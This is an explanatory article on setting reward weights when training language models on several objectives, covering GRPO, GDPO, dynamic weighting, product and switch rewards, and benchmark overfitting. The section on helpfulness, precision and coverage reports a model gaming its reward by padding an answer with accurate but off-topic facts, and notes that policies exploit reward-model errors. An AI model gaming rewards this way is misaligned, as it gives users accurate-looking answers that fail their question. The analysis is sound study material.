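# Choosing reward weights for several objectives without overfitting to the evaluation benchmarks

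## Training one model towards several goals

Developers often train one language model to be useful to the person asking, to state only what is true, and to leave out nothing important. They usually score each response separately on each goal, multiply each score by a number called the reward weight, and train the model to increase the sum. The weights determine how much of one goal the model will give up for another. Developers often choose them by training several versions of the model and comparing their scores on public benchmarks, the same tests they later use to report how good the model is. This can lead to overfitting, in which the weights fit the benchmark questions so closely that the model looks better on those questions than it does elsewhere.

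An objective is one thing the model should do well, and a reward component is the score a response gets on that objective during training.

### Rewards and the training loop

A language model responds to a prompt piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities that it computes. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The same prompt can therefore get different responses, and training depends on that variation. Lambert (2025) describes the training loop in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the adjusted model.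 The reward usually covers the response as a whole, so a false sentence in the middle of a good answer lowers the reward for all of it.

Sometimes a simple rule can supply the reward. For mathematics problems, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared the model's final answer with the known solution (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). No such rule can determine whether an explanation is helpful, so developers often use a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of responses in which people or another AI have marked the one they prefer. It gives a new response a higher score the more it resembles the preferred ones. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 such pairs. The other common choice is a judge model, a language model that receives written instructions, a prompt and two responses, and picks the better response. A judge needs no extra training, though some developers train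 models specifically for judging.

Both kinds of scorer make mistakes, and a policy under training will find them. If developers maximize the learned reward alone, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, which is the reason that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for adding a penalty on drift. The training then maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward, π the policy in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and is zero when the two are identical. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one lets it change more to increase the reward. Someone sets β by hand, so even training for a single objective involves one trade-off. According to Lambert, most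 systems that train on human preferences used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

A reward of 0.8 means little on its own, since it may be poor for an easy question and excellent for a hard one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), therefore compares responses to the same prompt. The model generates a group of responses, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The original version also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. Because only differences within the group matter, a reward that is the same for every response in it has no effect on training.

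### Helpfulness, precision and coverage

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from Meta to write long factual answers with fewer false statements. Three objectives matter for this task.

Helpfulness is how well a response serves the person who asked. A helpful response addresses the question and is worth reading. The usual measure is a judge model's win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the model's response to one from a reference model. The reference is often the model before training, in which case a win rate of 50% means no change.

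If a response makes T claims and evidence supports F of them, its precision is F/T. VeriScore, the claim checker that Chen and colleagues used, estimates this by splitting a response into single claims, searching the web for evidence on each, and having a language model decide whether the evidence supports the claim. The original program took about two minutes per response, far too slow for training. A faster version took less than five seconds.

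Coverage is the share of what a good answer should contain that the response includes. It is the hardest of the three to measure, because somebody would first have to list everything that belongs in the answer. VeriScore avoids this by dividing F, the number of supported claims in a response, by the median number of claims it extracts from responses on a given dataset. Chen and colleagues rejected that figure, partly because it can exceed 100%, and reported F itself as the detail level. F only approximates coverage, since it counts supported claims whether or not they are useful to the asker.

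Take an invented example. Somebody asks why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, collapsed in 1940, and the policy writes three answers:

- "Wind brought it down."
- "On 7 November 1940, a wind of about 40 miles an hour set the deck twisting. The deck was unusually slender. Much of the main span fell into the water, four months after the bridge had opened. Two motorists died. A replacement opened in 1945."
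- "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a suspension bridge. It crossed a strait of Puget Sound. Suspension bridges hang their decks from cables. The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883, the George Washington Bridge in 1931 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1937."

The long answer contains two errors. Nobody died except a dog, and the replacement opened in 1950. Counting the date, the wind, the deck, the fall and the four months as one claim each, the scores are these:

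| Answer | Supported claims (detail level) | All claims | Precision | Explains the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 | 100% | barely |
| Long | 5 | 7 | 71% | yes |
| Off the point | 6 | 6 | 100% | no |

Most people would want the long answer, ideally without its errors, but a reward for precision alone would rank it last. Rewarding detail as well would not put it first, because the answer about other bridges has perfect precision and the most supported claims of the three. A judge of helpfulness would probably pick the long answer, but rewarding helpfulness alone is not enough either. Chen and colleagues point out that even the best language models are unreliable at spotting false claims in a long response, so a judge could easily miss the error about the two motorists.

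Something very like the third answer appeared in training. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, the question was "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article and score very well on both precision and detail level. Earlier attempts to train for precision tended to produce shorter, less detailed responses, like the short answer. One correct fact earns the same perfect precision score as fifty, and it is much easier to produce without a mistake.

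A model that starts out weak can improve on all the objectives at once. The final model of Chen and colleagues beat its starting point on precision, detail level and win rate. The objectives conflict when a developer has to choose among the models that training could produce, because the most detailed model may not be the one judges prefer.

### Why somebody must pick the weights

GRPO needs one number per response, and three objectives give three. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, note that in general no single policy maximizes every reward at once, and they call the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround:

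R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

R₁ to Rₖ are the reward components and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. A scalarization is any rule that turns several scores into one reward. It is usually a weighted sum, but the scores can also be combined in other ways, such as by multiplying them.

Chen and colleagues used a reward that adds precision (weight 1), a term that grows with the level of detail (weight λ) and a judge model's verdict (weight μ). The verdict was 1 if the judge preferred the response to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another reward for factual answers, which combines a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question with a reward model for general quality, a reward for correct format and a penalty on length.

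Weighted sums are also used well outside factual writing. DeepSeek gave correctness and correct format equal weight when it trained the first version of its reasoning model. That version sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the next one the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but the company accepted the trade-off because people found the output easier to read.

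In the bridge example, the choice of weight alone can determine whether GRPO makes answers like the long one more or less likely. Suppose the reward is precision plus μ times the judge's verdict, and the judge gives 1 to the long answer and 0 to the other two. With μ = 0.2, the long answer gets 0.71 + 0.2 = 0.91 and the others get 1.00 each. The long answer is below the group average of 0.97, so GRPO makes answers like it less likely. With μ = 0.5, the long answer gets 1.21, which is above the new average of 1.07, so GRPO makes answers like it more likely. The direction changes at μ = 2/7, or about 0.29.

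Calculation can't settle which side of 0.29 is right, because that depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with an unhelpful reply. The answer could reasonably differ between a medical service and a trivia app. Theoretical work often takes the weights as given. In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, for instance, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) assume that the weights are known, that each lies between 0 and 1, and that they sum to 1. In practice, even developers who know what kind of model they want can't tell from a weight what model it will produce after thousands of rounds of training. So they train with one set of weights, look at the scores, and try another. Liang and colleagues observe that developers have to retune the weights for each new task.

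### Training, validation and test data

Choosing reward weights well depends on which scores practitioners look at. Machine learning has long used the holdout method for this. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it, practitioners split their data and keep part of it out of training. If they split it into three parts, each part has a different purpose.

In reinforcement learning, the training set consists of the prompts the policy learns from. Chen and colleagues had a language model write about 7,000 prompts and used 4,000 of them for reinforcement learning.

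Developers use the validation set to choose between settings. A developer who has trained five models, each with different weights, would score all five on the validation prompts and keep one.

The test set is for reporting results and should not influence any earlier choice. If neither the training nor the developer's decisions have depended on its questions, the score on them is a fair estimate of the score on other questions of the same kind.

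A benchmark is a public test with fixed questions and scoring, so that different groups can compare their models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the method as splitting the data into training and test sets, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. Chen and colleagues reported results on six benchmarks, including one with 250 questions about specific objects and one with 183 requests for a short biography of a named person.

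Reward weights are a setting like any other, so under the holdout method they should be chosen on the validation set. If a developer instead tries many weights and keeps those with the best test score, that score will overstate the model's performance, sometimes by a lot. Developers are still tempted to do this because customers and competitors look at benchmark scores. Lambert describes leading laboratories as using a few key evaluations to guide development and reporting scores on the core public set at the end. Laboratories also keep some evaluations apart as true test sets, but none discloses which.

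It is harder to keep the test set out of model selection when there are several objectives. With one objective, a program can pick the model with the best validation score, and nobody needs to see any other result. With three, one set of weights may give the highest precision and another the highest win rate, so someone has to look at both results and decide which model is preferable. If those results are benchmark scores, that person is choosing a model on the test set, even if nobody ran a formal search. What evidence can developers use to choose the weights if the same evidence must also show that the model is good?

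## What a reward weight does

Reward weights set the exchange rate between objectives. If the total reward is R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, a one-unit gain in R₁ offsets a loss of w₁/w₂ units in R₂. Training to maximize R therefore favors raising R₁ by one unit only if R₂ falls by less than w₁/w₂ units.

In the bridge example, winning the judge's vote added as much to the reward as μ units of precision. The direction of training changed at μ = 2/7 because the long answer was 2/7 of a unit less precise than the other two.

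### Exchange rates and importance

A reward weight sets how much of one objective is worth a given amount of another, so its effect depends on the units in which each objective is scored. If a developer starts scoring precision from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1 and leaves its weight unchanged, precision counts a hundred times as much as before, although the developer considers it no more important. People often read weights as degrees of importance, but a weight of 2 doesn't mean that an objective matters twice as much as one with a weight of 1.

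Equally weighted objectives can still affect the total reward unequally if their scores have different ranges. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) trained models to call software tools and scored each response on format and correctness. The format score was 0 or 1, and the correctness score ran from −3 to 3. With equal weights, going from the worst to the best correctness score raised the reward six times as much as getting the format right.

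A weighted sum also gives the same reward for each point gained on an objective, whatever the starting score. Going from 50% to 51% precision earns as much as going from 98% to 99%, which may not be what a medical publisher wants.

Reward weights determine which trade-offs training accepts, but the model and the task determine which trade-offs are available. Liu and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using one reward for correct answers and another for responses of at most 4,000 tokens (small pieces of text). Under GRPO, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.25 raised the share of responses over the limit only from 0.9% to 2.1%, compared with 54.2% before training. On most of the problems, the model could stay under the limit without losing accuracy, so a lower length weight had little effect. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems,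 the limit did reduce accuracy, and the same cut in the weight raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%.

### Stated and effective weights

Under GRPO, a component affects training only as far as it varies among the responses to a prompt. Suppose that precision has a weight of 1 and the judge's verdict a weight of 0.1, and that the model writes four responses:

| Response | Precision | Verdict | Weighted sum | Distance from the average |
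|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| D | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | −0.10 |

Precision and helpfulness have equal influence on this reward, even though precision has a weight of 1 and helpfulness has a weight of 0.1. In this group, precision has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the judge's helpfulness verdict has one of 0.5, so multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives 0.05 for both. Response B is more precise, response C won the judge's vote, and the two receive the same reward.

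In a plain sum, a component's effective weight is its stated weight times its standard deviation within the group, so it depends on the prompt as well as the reward. If all four responses to a question are equally precise, the differences in their total reward come entirely from the verdict, however small its weight. Components that overlap act like one component with a larger weight. For example, if clear answers tend to be correct, the rewards for clarity and correctness push in the same direction.

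### Normalizing the sum or the components

In symbols, the normalized score that GRPO gives a response, called its advantage, is

A = (R − group average of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

Because the division applies to the whole sum, it preserves the balance between components within a group. It also cancels any common factor, so doubling every weight changes nothing. But it does change how groups compare with each other. Liu and colleagues show this with two responses and two components that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the worse response fails on both components. If the better one succeeds on one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If it succeeds on both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the second success leaves the advantages unchanged.

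Their alternative, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each component before adding:

A = w₁ · (R₁ − average of R₁) / (standard deviation of R₁) + w₂ · (R₂ − average of R₂) / (standard deviation of R₂)

One success gives advantages of ±0.71 and two successes give ±1.41. A final step then rescales these advantages over the whole batch of prompts so that they do not grow with the number of reward components.

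Separate normalization does not help with every group. Liu and colleagues also consider a group of three responses that each have a total reward of 1, two by succeeding on the first component and one by succeeding on the second. They expect GDPO to give these responses nonzero advantages. The advantages for each component are nonzero, but with equal weights they cancel, so all three responses get a total advantage of zero, as they do under GRPO.

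The main experiment was the tool-calling task. The researchers, most of them at the chipmaker Nvidia, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples with equal weights and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. These are averages over five training runs:

| Model and training | Tool-call accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
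| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The version without the division also gives more credit for meeting two objectives than for meeting one, so it is a natural alternative. The model trained with it learned to call tools about as well as one trained with ordinary GRPO, but it never learned the format.

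The difference was larger in mathematics. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.8% of AIME problems before training with the length limit. After training, it solved 23.1% with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO, and the GDPO version also broke the limit less often. Both versions used the same stated weights, so reporting the weights without the normalization leaves out part of the trade-off.

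Other groups have found less consistent gains from GDPO. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison on a newer version of the leaderboard. GDPO scored 1.3 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 0.7 points lower with the larger. Liang and colleagues found that GDPO scored higher on science questions with two models and lower with a third. Researchers have still adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it with a weighted sum of normalized components to train a search agent.

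GDPO also changes what a weight means. In the table of four responses, it would give precision ten times the influence of the verdict, as the stated weights suggest. But a vote would be worth only 1 percentage point of precision, down from 10. (A vote is two standard deviations of the verdict, which contributes 0.2 at a weight of 0.1. One point of precision is a fifth of a standard deviation, which also contributes 0.2 at a weight of 1.) On a prompt where precision had a standard deviation of 20 points, a vote would be worth 4 points. A developer who has decided how many false claims a more helpful answer is worth can set that trade-off in a plain sum, but under GDPO the same weights would produce a different trade-off on each prompt.

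### Why effective weights drift during training

The spread of a reward component's scores changes as the model learns. If each response scores 0 or 1 and a share p scores 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the responses score 1 and about 0.1 when 99% do. In a summed reward, a component that scores formatting can therefore lose four fifths of its effective weight while its stated weight stays the same.

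Reward components also approach their maximum at different times. When He and colleagues trained a model to call tools, correctness leveled off after 25 to 30 steps, and format began to improve quickly only after that. Any fixed pair of weights therefore had a different effect at step 20 than at step 60.

A component has less influence on the advantages as the model masters it, because the spread of its scores shrinks, but He and colleagues argue that its influence falls too little. Suppose four responses score 0.94, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97 on a component that the model has nearly mastered. On a second component, which the model is just beginning to learn, the first response scores 0.04 and the others score 0. The sums are 0.98, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97. GRPO gives the first response an advantage of zero, although it is the only one to have made progress, and gives the second an advantage of 1.63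 for what may be luck.

GDPO can go wrong even when the progress is large, because it scales every component to the same spread. If the first of four responses is 0.05 below the average on the mastered component, the second is 0.05 above it, and the other two are at the average, the first two get −1.41 and +1.41 after normalization. If only the first response scores on the second component, it gets 1.73 there, whatever its score, and the other three get −0.58 each. Adding the two components gives the first response 0.32 and the second 0.84, so GDPO favors the second.

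Both examples treat the remaining variation in a mastered component as noise. That is plausible for a reward model that gives slightly different scores to equally good answers, but less so for a claim checker. If average precision has reached 97%, the remaining differences may come from the claims the developer most wants to remove.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Some developers set weights once, from statistics of the data, while others change them during training. Three methods of the second kind appeared between September 2025 and August 2026. They adjust the weights according to how learning is progressing, whereas constrained training adjusts a multiplier until the model meets a threshold.

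Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, proposed two versions, partly because a fixed weighted sum can miss some of the best trade-offs. The first version keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor. To find the factor, the program scores the model on validation data after every step and treats the scores as a point in space, with one axis per objective. The hypervolume is the size of the region that the points found so far cover, meaning all the combinations of scores that at least one of them equals or beats. If the newest point enlarges it by ΔHV, the factor becomes

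0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the factor lies between 0.5 and 2. It multiplies every component equally, so it doesn't change the exchange rate the developer set. GRPO's division would also cancel the factor unless the reward includes the penalty on drift, so it is not obvious why this version should have much effect with GRPO. With REINFORCE, an older algorithm, this version beat fixed weights on all three objectives for two of the three weightings. For the third weighting, it did worse than fixed weights on two objectives.

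The second version changes the weights themselves. It computes a gradient for each objective, which is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to raise that objective fastest, and then updates

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(s · Iᵢ), with Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · (∇J₁ + … + ∇Jₖ)

before rescaling the weights to sum to 1. Jᵢ is the model's average score on objective i, ∇Jᵢ is its gradient and s is a step size. The product Iᵢ is large when an objective still has a steep gradient and when improving it also improves the others. An objective that conflicts with the rest therefore loses weight. Lu and colleagues derive the rule by asking which weights would most improve the plain, unweighted average of the objectives at the next step. The method needs no preferences from the developer because it already contains one, an exchange rate of one to one in whatever units the components happen to have.

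Lu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Clarity meant the presence of step words such as "first" and "second". The weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the adjusted weights gave 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens per response and a clarity score of 0.98. The most accurate of three fixed weightings gave the same accuracy, but with 831 tokens and a clarity score of 0.95. The optimizer settings seem to have mattered about as much as the weighting method. In the paper's experiment with the first version, which used different settings, fixed weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 reached 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.97.

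Users of the method still have to choose those settings. For the second version, the researchers searched over three learning rates, four learning-rate schedules, three strengths of regularization and two settings for each of two limits on how far one update may go, among other things. For the first version, they tried four formulas for the factor and kept the most stable. The tables list the values they searched but not the data they used to choose among them. The method also made each training step take about 2.6 to 2.9 times as long when He and colleagues ran it with two components.

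Stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW) needs only the mean and standard deviation of each reward component. It weights each component by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, as a share of the total over all components. For a 0-or-1 component, that coefficient is 1 when half the responses succeed and about 0.1 when 99% do, so a component the model has mastered gets about a tenth of the weight of one it has half learned. GDPO applies this weight to the normalized component, but GRPO applies it to the raw component, whose spread has already shrunk, so the effective weight falls twice.

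SAW added less than 3% to training time. It raised tool-calling accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points across two models and both algorithms, GRPO and GDPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 under GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 under GDPO. He and colleagues averaged over four evaluation runs. These averages give little indication of how much the results would vary if the models were trained again, and gains of this size could be within that variation.

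SAW has almost no settings of its own to tune, and for tool calling the researchers copied the training settings from earlier work, but two choices remain. The first is how to shift the scores. The coefficient of variation isn't meaningful for negative scores, so the program first shifts each component to start near zero, and the shift affects the weight. For example, a correctness score with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6 has a coefficient of 0.25. Adding 3 to every score, which moves the range from [−3, 3] to [0, 6], lowers the coefficient to 0.11. The second choice is how much priority to give each objective. He et al. allow for a fixed priority weight on each component, which SAW multiplies by its own weight, and developers who care more about one objective still have to pick that number.

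Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure saturation directly. If a component's average in the current batch is a fraction s of the way from its minimum to its maximum, its weight becomes

w · (1 − s)^γ

and multiplies the component as normalized by GDPO. With γ = 0 the method is GDPO. With γ = 0.75, a component at 95% of its range keeps 11% of its stated weight, and one at 40% keeps 68%, so equal stated weights turn into a ratio of more than six to one.

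This can change whether training makes a response more or less likely. If a response gets +1 for a component at 95% of its range and −0.5 for one at 40%, GDPO would make it more likely. Wang and colleagues prove that the sign changes at γ* = ln χ / ln(b₂/b₁), where χ is the ratio of the gain to the loss and b₁ and b₂ are the remaining room in the first and second components. In this example, γ* is ln 2 / ln 12, or about 0.28, and any larger γ makes the response less likely.

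Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, with rewards for correct and short answers. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The new method scored 7 points higher in accuracy than GDPO, but its responses were three quarters longer. It may be a better method, or it may only have made a different trade-off between accuracy and length. The comparison with SAW is cleaner because the response lengths match, but the 2.5-point lead comes from comparing two training runs with three, and the standard deviations are about 2 points.

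The exponent γ must also be chosen, and Wang and colleagues used different values in different experiments. They call 0.75 an empirical compromise, based on both rewards measured on problems from the DeepScaleR collection, which also supplied the training problems. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.75 increased correctness by 0.048 and lowered the length reward by 0.043. Raising it to 1 would have increased correctness by another 0.007 and lowered the length reward by another 0.024. Choosing 0.75 over both alternatives therefore implies an exchange rate, with one unit of correctness worth between 0.9 and 3.4 units of length reward. For a smaller model, they compared five values of γ on the same five benchmarks they use to report results. The best average came from 0.5, but their main comparison uses 0.25, so that result, at least, does not come from picking the best-scoring value.

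Saturation also depends on the scorer. If a claim checker wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, even a perfect model will have an average measured precision near 90%. The formula would treat the missing 10% as room for improvement and keep giving weight to precision, even though the model cannot improve it further.

### Products, switches and lexicographic order

In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one component can always make up for a low score on another. Developers who find that unacceptable, usually because one of the objectives is safety, have combined scores in other ways. In the formulas below, h is a helpfulness score and s is a safety score, both between 0 and 1.

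OpenAI multiplied them when it trained GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a replacement that scores the response instead. One reward model rates how well the response follows the safety policy, and another rates how much it helps, either directly or by offering a safe alternative. The reward is

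r = h · s

A response with a severe violation has a safety score of s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe, but its helpfulness score h is low, so its reward is also low.

OpenAI tested the approach by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The new version was safer on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. On plainly malicious requests, it was about as safe as the old one, and its safe responses scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Human reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the old version's, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of cases and the old one in 30%. These results are good evidence for the new safety training as a whole, which also included new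 example responses, but they don't show that multiplying the two scores works better than adding them, because neither version was trained on a sum.

Liang and colleagues did make that comparison, as a baseline for their own method, and neither rule was consistently better. On science questions, the product scored higher overall than the sum with one model (44.4 against 41.4) and lower with two others (54.3 against 63.2, and 67.6 against 68.7). In tool calling, correct format reached 88% with the product and 64% with the sum. For helpfulness and safety, the setting closest to OpenAI's, the two rules performed almost identically.

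Multiplying a helpfulness score h by a safety score s weights the two implicitly. A small gain in safety is worth h/s times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness, so safety counts for more when it is low. In the more general formula hᵃ · sᵇ, the exponents act as weights, and a plain product sets both to 1. A product also depends on where each score's zero is set. Adding 0.2 to every safety score would make no difference to a weighted sum under GRPO, but in a product it would let a severe violation receive a positive reward.

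Meta used a switch for Llama 2, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues described in 2023. Before a final rescaling, the reward was

r = s if the prompt was one flagged as risky or if s < 0.15, and r = h otherwise

The threshold of 0.15 takes the place of a weight. The reward depends only on the safety score when that score is below the threshold and, on ordinary prompts, only on the helpfulness score when the safety score is above it. The rule assumes that the two scales are comparable, since the reward switches from one to the other at the threshold. For example, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.10 earns 0.14 when its safety score is 0.14, but only 0.10 when its safety score improves to 0.16.

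In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues tested a milder version of the switch, in which the model earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. The weight on length then had the expected effect. Under GRPO, cutting it from 1 to 0.25 raised the share of responses over the length limit from 10.7% to 20.2%, and average accuracy from 68.3% to 70.6%. Without the condition, the same cut changed the share over the limit by about one percentage point. Making one reward conditional on another can thus make the first one's weight more useful, but the weight still has to be chosen.

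The strictest rule is lexicographic order, which ranks responses by their scores on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. The exchange rate is infinite, since no gain on the second objective can make up for even the smallest loss on the first. EvoIdeator (2026), a method for training models to develop research ideas, uses lexicographic rewards.

In the invented example below, the four rules select three different responses. The sum gives each score a weight of 0.5, the switch is set for an ordinary prompt, and the lexicographic order puts safety first.

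| Response | h | s | Sum | Product | Switch | Lexicographic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with some risky detail | 0.95 | 0.40 | **0.68** | 0.38 | **0.95** | 3 |
| Answer in general terms | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | **0.42** | 0.60 | 2 |
| Polite refusal | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.20 | **1** |
| Dangerous instructions | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4 |

Multiplying the scores favors the answer in general terms, but so would adding them with weights of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety. Choosing how to combine the scores is therefore partly the same decision as choosing the weights.

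Even lexicographic order, which ranks answers by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, involves a trade-off in practice. Scores with many decimals almost never tie, so the second objective hardly ever counts unless the developer rounds the first. If safety is rounded to steps of 0.1 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, any weighted sum that gives safety more than ten times the weight of helpfulness produces the same ranking as lexicographic order. With steps of 0.5, more than twice the weight is enough. By choosing the step size, the developer decides how large a difference in safety to ignore for the sake of a more helpful answer.

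## How weights are set, with one case in full

Developers choose weights, exponents and thresholds by judgment, compute them from the training data, or try several values and keep the one that scores best. A weight can overfit to a benchmark only if the benchmark influenced the choice of that weight. One reward often contains numbers set in several of these ways, so each number needs to be checked separately.

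### Judgment and equal weights

The simplest choice is to add the components and write no weights at all. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) takes this route for questions that require a model to combine several facts. The reward is

R = (score for the final answer) + (average factuality score of the reasoning steps)

The reward includes the factuality of the steps because it can differ between responses even when every response to a hard question ends in a wrong answer. In that case, a reward for the answer alone would be the same for every response, and GRPO would have no difference to learn from.

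Leaving out the weights gives each component a weight of 1, which still determines how much of one component makes up for a loss in the other. If answer correctness and the factuality of the reasoning are each scored from 0 to 1, a wrong answer whose reasoning is entirely factual earns the same reward as a right answer whose reasoning is entirely false, which a developer might not want.

Equal weights use no data, so they can't overfit. Weights set by judgment share this advantage, as long as the developer actually decides them in advance. But judgment needs units that people understand. Someone can weigh a judge's vote against percentage points of precision, but few people could say how many units of one reward model's output are worth a unit of another's.

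### Weights from statistics of the training data

When the units mean little, developers can at least put the components on a common scale. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to summarize several documents at once. For the first reward component, a larger model lists the topics of each source document and of the summary, and a program scores how closely the lists match. The second component rewards summaries for staying near a target length. Each component's weight is

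w = (emphasis factor) / (standard deviation of the component)

and a final step rescales the weights to sum to 1. The researchers measured the standard deviations on about 5% of the training set. The emphasis factor is 2 for topics and 1 for length.

Suppose the topic score has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the length score has one of 0.20. The formula gives weights of 40 and 5, or 0.89 and 0.11 after rescaling. Multiplying each rescaled weight by its score's standard deviation gives effective weights of about 0.044 and 0.022. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two components equally influential, and the emphasis factor then makes topic count twice as much as length.

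GDPO also divides by the standard deviation, but for each group of responses at every step. Li and colleagues did it once, so the relative scaling of their two components stays fixed throughout training, while the effective weights can drift. Their standard deviations also include differences between sets of documents, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average. The ratio of the two components' actual influence may therefore differ from two to one even at the start.

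The emphasis factor is the part of this formula that can't be calculated from training statistics. The researchers took the value of 2 from earlier work on summarization and describe it as a setting they selected on a development (validation) set, which follows the holdout method. They don't report the other values or the score they used to choose between them, so it is hard to tell how much the choice mattered. In a later experiment, they added a third component for word overlap with a human-written summary and used their judgment to give it the same weight as the topic score.

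*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a training statistic for a different purpose, to find out which components to trust. Its reward model scores a response on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding hate speech, and then combines the ten scores. To train it, the team had a large language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on each rule from 0 to 1. People had already marked the response they preferred in each pair.

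For each rule, the researchers computed the entropy of its ratings,

H = −Σ p(z) · log p(z)

where p(z) is the share of responses with rating z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating, and highest if all ratings are equally common. They also computed each rule's accuracy, meaning how often it gave the higher rating to the response people preferred. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on one collection of pairs, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. The extended version, *ENCORE* (2025), adds a correlation of −0.94 with a smaller rating model and a larger dataset, and one of −0.89 with twenty rules in place of ten.

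The weight of rule k is then

wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / (exp(−H₁/τ) + … + exp(−H₁₀/τ))

The temperature τ controls how strongly entropy affects a rule's weight. At τ = 2, a rule with an entropy of 1 gets 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2. At τ = 0.5, the ratio is 7.4, and at a very high temperature all rules get nearly the same weight. Li and colleagues used τ = 2, which they call the default. They give no reason for it and report no results for other values, even in the appendices of the extended version. Nothing suggests that they picked it for its benchmark score, but a reader can't tell what evidence the choice rests on.

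This value has a mild effect. If the ratings come in steps of 0.1, their entropy can't exceed log 11 (about 2.4), so no rule can have more than about 3.3 times the weight of another.

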